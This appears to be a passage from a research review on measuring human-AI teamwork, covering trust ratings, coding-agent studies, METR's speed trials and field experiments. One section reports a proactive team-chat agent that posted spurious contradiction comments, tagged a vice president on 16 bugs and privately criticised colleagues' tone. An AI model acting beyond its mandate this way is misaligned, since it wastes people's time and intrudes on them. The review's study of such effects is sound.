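Only the difference in cohesion is significant, but the study does not rule out an effect of winning on trust. The four differences are about the same size, and those for trust and satisfaction are less certain because people's answers varied more. For trust, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 2.10, so winning could have had no effect or a very large one. With 13 winners and eight others, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

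Some of the winners may also have had good reason to trust the AI more. The AI always played at a rating of 1500, while the participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200 and each faced an opponent close to their own level. Weak players therefore had a partner much better than their opponent, which would make both winning and trust more likely, while strong players had a partner worse than their opponent.

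The second study, *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. It covers 1,095 missions in which three people defused bombs in a version of Minecraft. An AI adviser sent them suggestions about teamwork but did none of the task itself. Afterwards, the players rated their team and the adviser.

The researchers had used tests and questionnaires to classify teams as having high or low potential for the task and for teamwork. Teams with high potential rated both their team and the adviser higher. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gap was due to the team's score. For satisfaction with the team's planning, for example, the gap between teams with high and low potential for the task was 0.418, of which an estimated 0.320 (76%) was due to the score.

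| | Ratings of the team | Ratings of the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap that went through the score | 33% to 76% | 0.3% to 14% (not significant) |
| Additional variation in ratings that the score explained | 28% to 40% | 1.3% at most |

Even players' opinions on whether the adviser had improved the score were almost unrelated to the score itself. Bendell and colleagues suggest that players may not have seen the adviser as part of the team or held it responsible for the result. A simpler possibility is that the players were right, since the advisers had no large effect on performance overall and a high score was therefore not evidence of good advice.

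The link between the score and the team ratings also has more than one explanation. Players may have rated their team more highly because it scored well, or good planning may have produced both the score and the high rating for planning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask for ratings before they reveal the score, or randomly give some teams an easier mission. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Only 276 people, most of them young men, played the 1,095 missions, and one of them played 131 times.

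These studies suggest that the result affects ratings of an AI more when the AI helps to produce it. The chess partner made half of every decision, while the adviser only sent messages. Ratings of AI teammates may therefore also depend on the result, but neither study included more than one AI. With several, a win could raise the ratings of all of them, including one that did nothing. Researchers could check whether each agent's rating follows the team's score or the agent's own record in the log.

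### How closely ratings follow results

Hornbæk and Law's analysis shows how weak the relationship between ratings and results can be. They divided measures into effectiveness (such as few errors), efficiency (such as speed) and satisfaction. These are the average correlations:

| Measures | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | .164 | .102 to .226 |
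| Efficiency and satisfaction | .196 | .132 to .260 |
| Effectiveness and efficiency | .247 | .188 to .306 |

A correlation of .164 means that effectiveness explains less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction. But the relationship was positive in 86% of the studies, so people do tend to be more satisfied when they make fewer errors.

People were not much better at judging their own performance. In the six studies that measured both how accurate people thought they were and how accurate they actually were, the average correlation between the two was .22, which was not significantly different from zero. A survey item such as "we performed well" is therefore a poor substitute for counting completed tasks.

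*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) found much stronger correlations, from .44 to .60, between measures taken for each task in 90 usability tests. These tests came from industry, according to *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), whereas Hornbæk and Law used published research. Hornbæk and Law had already discussed an earlier result of about .5. They suggested it was higher than theirs partly because it came from a few simple measures and because participants gave a rating after every task instead of once or twice per study.

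In team experiments, surveying participants after each round would show more clearly whether their ratings follow results. A participant who plays five rounds and answers one survey at the end has to combine good and bad rounds into a single rating.

Both analyses concern ordinary software, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from AI teammates. In the chess study, the difference in trust corresponds to a correlation of about .35 between winning and trust. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.09 to .68, so the result is compatible with both the weak and the strong correlations.

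Researchers have also pooled results on trust in machines. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation of .34 between trust and the factors that might influence it. That correlation does not show whether teams with more trust perform better.

Ratings can be useful even when they correlate weakly with performance. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the predictive robot saved only about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per round compared with the robot that adjusted later, but its ratings were 0.9 to 1.4 points higher on a 7-point scale. Participants noticed a difference in behaviour that was barely visible in the completion times.

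### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

A trust rating also does not show whether people act on what an agent does. In Bendell and colleagues' survey, a player could agree with the item "I felt comfortable depending on the advisor" and still ignore every suggestion. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, measured trust perceptions and trust behaviours separately for a similar reason.

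People can also rely on an agent they do not trust. One of the chess players let the AI choose moves when time was short, because even a poor decision would be quick. Another let it choose a piece to see whether it would notice that one was in danger. A log would record both choices as reliance, without showing the players' reasons.

More trust is not always better. Schmutz and colleagues report in a review that trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time, after people overestimate them at first. Falling trust scores in a survey may therefore only mean that people have learned what the agents can do, not that the team is getting worse.

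To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers need to compare it with the agent's record. That is hard with an item such as "I trusted agent C", because nobody knows what level of reliability a 4 stands for. They could instead ask people how many of the next ten orders each agent will pack correctly, and then count. Here is an invented example:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average | Average error |
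|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders packed correctly | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.0 | – |
| First person's estimate | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Second person's estimate | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.3 | 0.7 |

The first person's average is exactly right only because the errors cancel out. The second person trusts the agents less but judges them more accurately.

Even with a perfect estimate, a person may not know how much weight to give an agent's opinion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically how a person combines their own information with an AI's. In this model, trust is the weight the person puts on the AI's information, and a separate quantity describes how well they allow for the overlap between the two. The model shows that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. With several agents, the person would also have to judge how much the agents' information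 overlaps, and none of the trust items above measures that judgment.

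## Observation of people and AI agents at work

A task at work can take days, whereas a game session lasts minutes and the software keeps score. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the result of the work is good, and people choose how much to hand over to agents. In *Atlas* (2026), 12 researchers and engineers who used coding agents nearly every day reported runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. They also said that written plans left the agents with choices to make during a run.

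Most studies of people who run several software agents include either a record of the work or the workers' own ratings, but not both. The stronger evidence about quality comes from studies of people who worked with a single AI.

### Developers who run several agents at once

Usage logs suggest that running many agents is still unusual. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* counted how many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code each user had active at once over 30 days. For 84% of users, the peak was one or two, though the count leaves out agents from other companies. But according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of work a day with the company's Codex agent, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Neither figure comes with ratings or a measure of the work's quality.

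In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to pairing the two kinds of measure for several agents. They first interviewed 14 developers with plenty of experience running agents in parallel. On average, these developers did 45% of their coding with several agents, 49% with one and 6% without AI. The most common setup was three sessions at once. They usually started another agent to fill the time while they waited for the first, but all 14 said that keeping track took effort. Sometimes they found an agent still waiting for an answer to a question it had asked. The same kind of delay lowers fan-out when one person supervises several drones.

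The researchers then built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run at the same time, records each session and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small software projects, using the dashboard for only one. Each project had six tickets, or requests to change the software. The order of the two conditions and the project done with the dashboard varied between participants.

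| Measure | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Felt efficiency (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 5.44 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
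| Felt success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All the differences are significant except the last two. With 16 participants, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a moderate gain in control. The interviews suggest that any gain would be small, though. Some developers said that checking each session by hand had kept them familiar with the work and that they lost this when the dashboard did the tracking, and one admitted to "not thinking as hard".

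The ticket count is a weak measure of quality. Long and colleagues checked that each ticket reported as finished matched a change in the code, but participants did not have to review the code. Nine participants said the dashboard made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' output, four said verification was easier with it, and three said it was easier without it. Some of the 63% rise in speed could therefore come from faulty work that nobody caught.

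The experiment also compared tools rather than numbers of agents, since participants could run several agents in both conditions. Those with the dashboard ran about one more agent at their peak, but they also received a work plan from a separate AI model, so the extra agent may not explain their better performance. The dashboard's true effect could be larger than measured, because 14 of the 16 participants finished every ticket with it and had no chance to do more. Six of the eight people who used the dashboard first also said they applied what they had learned from it when they worked without it.

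### Finishing more and understanding less

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, looked more closely at the quality of work done with one agent. They observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. All used the same coding agent for 30 minutes on a task the company had given job applicants, who had several days to complete it without AI. Participants talked through their thinking as they worked.

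The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset did not record who had left, so participants needed a substitute label, and agents tended to make mistakes at this step. For example, an agent might label everyone who often works late as likely to leave, then use late working hours to predict that label. The model will seem very accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule, a problem data scientists call label leakage.

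Two researchers rated how much the person directed each session, from 1 (the agent works autonomously) to 5 (full human involvement). People who were more involved tended to finish less of the task (rank correlation ρ = −0.59, p = .006) but could explain more of what they had made (ρ = 0.73, p = .001). One designer sent the agent two prompts and handed in a complete notebook, but could answer none of the questions about it. A data scientist finished an eighth of the task and could answer every question about their own work.

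Ma and colleagues also write in their abstract that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weak. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, but the difference was not significant.

The scoring may also favour people who built less. Graders awarded up to two points each for handling the missing data, constructing the label, avoiding leakage and testing the model properly, and they skipped the last two items if there was no model. In an invented example, two people each earn three of the four points for the first two items. One stops there and scores 75%. The other builds a model with leakage but tests it properly, scoring five out of eight, or 63%.

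Still, 11 of the 15 participants who built a model had label leakage in it, and none of the 11 noticed the mistake. Four of the 11 counted as experts in the study, so expertise was not enough to prevent it.

Participants' ratings would not have reliably revealed these problems. People who trusted AI more before the task were more confident in their output afterwards (ρ = 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (ρ = 0.53), but their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid. Participants also rated their usual involvement on the same 1-to-5 scale. Seven of the 12 novices rated themselves as more involved than the researchers observed, and none rated themselves as less involved. Part of this gap could be due to the task, since people may hand more work to AI when they lack the skills to do it themselves.

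The study has little evidence about working with several agents. Two participants had the main agent start subagents to share the work, but the subagents took longer than expected and both participants ran out of time. The half-hour limit probably also made the conflict between finishing and understanding worse, because nobody could finish first and study the result later.

### Felt speed and measured speed

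Even experienced workers can misjudge whether AI saves them time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomized trial in 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so this is evidence about a single assistant that is now well out of date.

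The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that they had forecast a speedup of 20% to 24%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The METR trial shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. It does not show that AI slows developers down in general. *From Determinism to Delegation* also describes three company experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, in which people with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most in those experiments, whereas METR had chosen people who already knew their projects very well.

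In an update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

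The second trial's results suggest a speedup, but METR considers them very weak evidence for the size of the effect. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

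Self-reports are much more favorable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, a 67% cut in time. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so both results could be right. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

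Measured task times are hard to interpret when a developer runs several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents at 10:00, each on a task that would take 40 minutes by hand, moves between them and finishes all three tasks at 11:00. Timing each task from start to finish gives 60 minutes, which is 50% longer than by hand. Dividing the developer's hour among the tasks gives 20 minutes each, which is half the time by hand. METR found its time records unreliable for developers who worked this way.

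Transcripts offer another way to estimate how long people spend working. In February 2026, a METR researcher tried this with seven colleagues' Claude Code sessions, treating the messages they typed as a sign that they were working. When one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions can look like messages from a person. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no cases of this confusion, but it could become more common as people hand over more of the coordination to agents.

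### A field experiment with product developers

Workers can also underrate what they produce with AI. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this, among other things, in an experiment at Procter & Gamble. *Organization Science* published the final version of the paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, in June 2026, but the experiment took place in mid-2024 with a tool based on GPT-4.

The researchers analysed results from 791 employees, who spent a day developing new product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Specialists scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. The table shows average differences from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations. The emotion columns show how much people's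 ratings changed from the start to the end of the task.

| Condition | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, no AI | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The AI users also felt more enthusiastic and less anxious, but they were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people who worked alone without AI to expect a place in the top 10%. The METR developers overestimated the benefit of AI and these employees seem to have underestimated it, so researchers cannot correct self-reports simply by adjusting them downward.

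The experiment included pairs with and without AI, so unlike Nixon and colleagues' rescue discussion, it can show what an AI adds to an existing team. Pairs with AI produced work that was 0.15 standard deviations higher in quality, but the difference was not significant (p = .242). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.39, so AI may have helped pairs considerably or not at all.

Other factors may have contributed to the AI users' advantage. They had an hour of training in the tool, including recommended prompts. Their proposals were also longer, at nearly 900 words compared with about 380 for people who worked alone without AI. The specialists may have mistaken length for thoroughness, or guessed which proposals came from AI.

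AI seems to have helped people produce ideas more than choose between them. Everyone came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for AI users. The AI users still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

This evidence is about one AI, which was closer to an adviser than a teammate. It answered when people asked, and they decided what to submit. But many relied on it heavily, keeping more than 75% of its text in their proposals.

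### A proactive agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. Without being asked, it took part in group chats and shared documents, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and sent people private messages. Each team had its own copy with its own memory, so this is evidence about one agent working with several people.

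The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams who had used the agent for one week to five months. Opinions ranged from "lifesaver" to a nuisance that people had learned to ignore. For one team, the agent found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved it. Another time, it covered documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences between successive drafts. Developers had to read all the comments, and one participant said that this "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

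The agent also affected how colleagues treated each other. One participant noticed that people had stopped answering requests for help in the chat because the agent had already reacted and they assumed it was dealing with the problem. Others moved sensitive conversations to channels without the agent. After the agent privately criticised people's tone, one team member felt obliged to be positive all the time. Counting bugs filed or meetings scheduled would not capture these effects, and might make unnecessary meetings look like useful work by the agent.

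The interviews cannot show how common these experiences were, because the researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views. The story about unanswered requests came from one person. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but separate researchers ran the interviews and did not give the developers the raw data.

The teams also left a log of more than 41,000 chat turns, about a quarter of them from the agent, but the paper uses it only to describe the scale of the trial. Researchers could use such a log to test the explanation about unanswered requests. They could have the agent wait ten minutes before responding to a random half of the requests, then compare how often a colleague stepped in on those requests and on the rest. Without the random delay, the comparison would be misleading because the agent may respond first to the easiest requests.

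### What field studies gain and lose

People's choices are more informative when they have real consequences. At Procter & Gamble, the best proposals went to the heads of the business units, so participants had a reason to care about quality. The developers who tested the dashboard had no customers and lost nothing by accepting code they had not read.

Studies at work can also last long enough for people to adapt. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026), developers in industry tried an agent on two separate days and did not benefit from it, although earlier research had found that a language model could perform key steps of the tasks. The developers were still learning to use the agent and its text-based interface, so the result may reflect those first two days more than the agent itself. With more practice, people might also learn which of an agent's mistakes to look for, or they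 might stop checking its work for mistakes.

Field studies usually lack random assignment. Teams that choose to adopt an agent may be more curious or more patient than those that don't. In the study of the proactive agent, people who saw it as their own team's experiment forgave its early faults, while one person who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented even its attempts to help. Comparing teams that adopted the agent with teams that refused it would mix up the agent's effect with the effect of these attitudes. The Procter & Gamble experiment shows that random assignment is possible at work, but the experiment lasted only a day.

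It is also hard to find a common score for different tasks, such as fixing a bug and writing a design document. Some researchers therefore count how much of an agent's work people keep. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final version. This measures acceptance more than quality, because a developer may discard good code after trying out an idea or keep bad code that they never read.

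Work logs are rarely complete. They often cover one company's tool and leave out meetings, reading and thinking. They can also miss the most relevant behaviour, since people who are uncomfortable with an agent may move their conversations elsewhere. The logs also need interpretation. Anthropic has a model read Claude Code transcripts and label what each session was for, then compares the labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to the code, though this comparison can't confirm that the changes improved it.

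METR is considering a trial that randomizes developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise for the same number of participants. The design would also make it easier to study people who run several agents, because researchers could count what each person finished in a month and have reviewers judge its quality, without working out how many minutes each person spent on each task.
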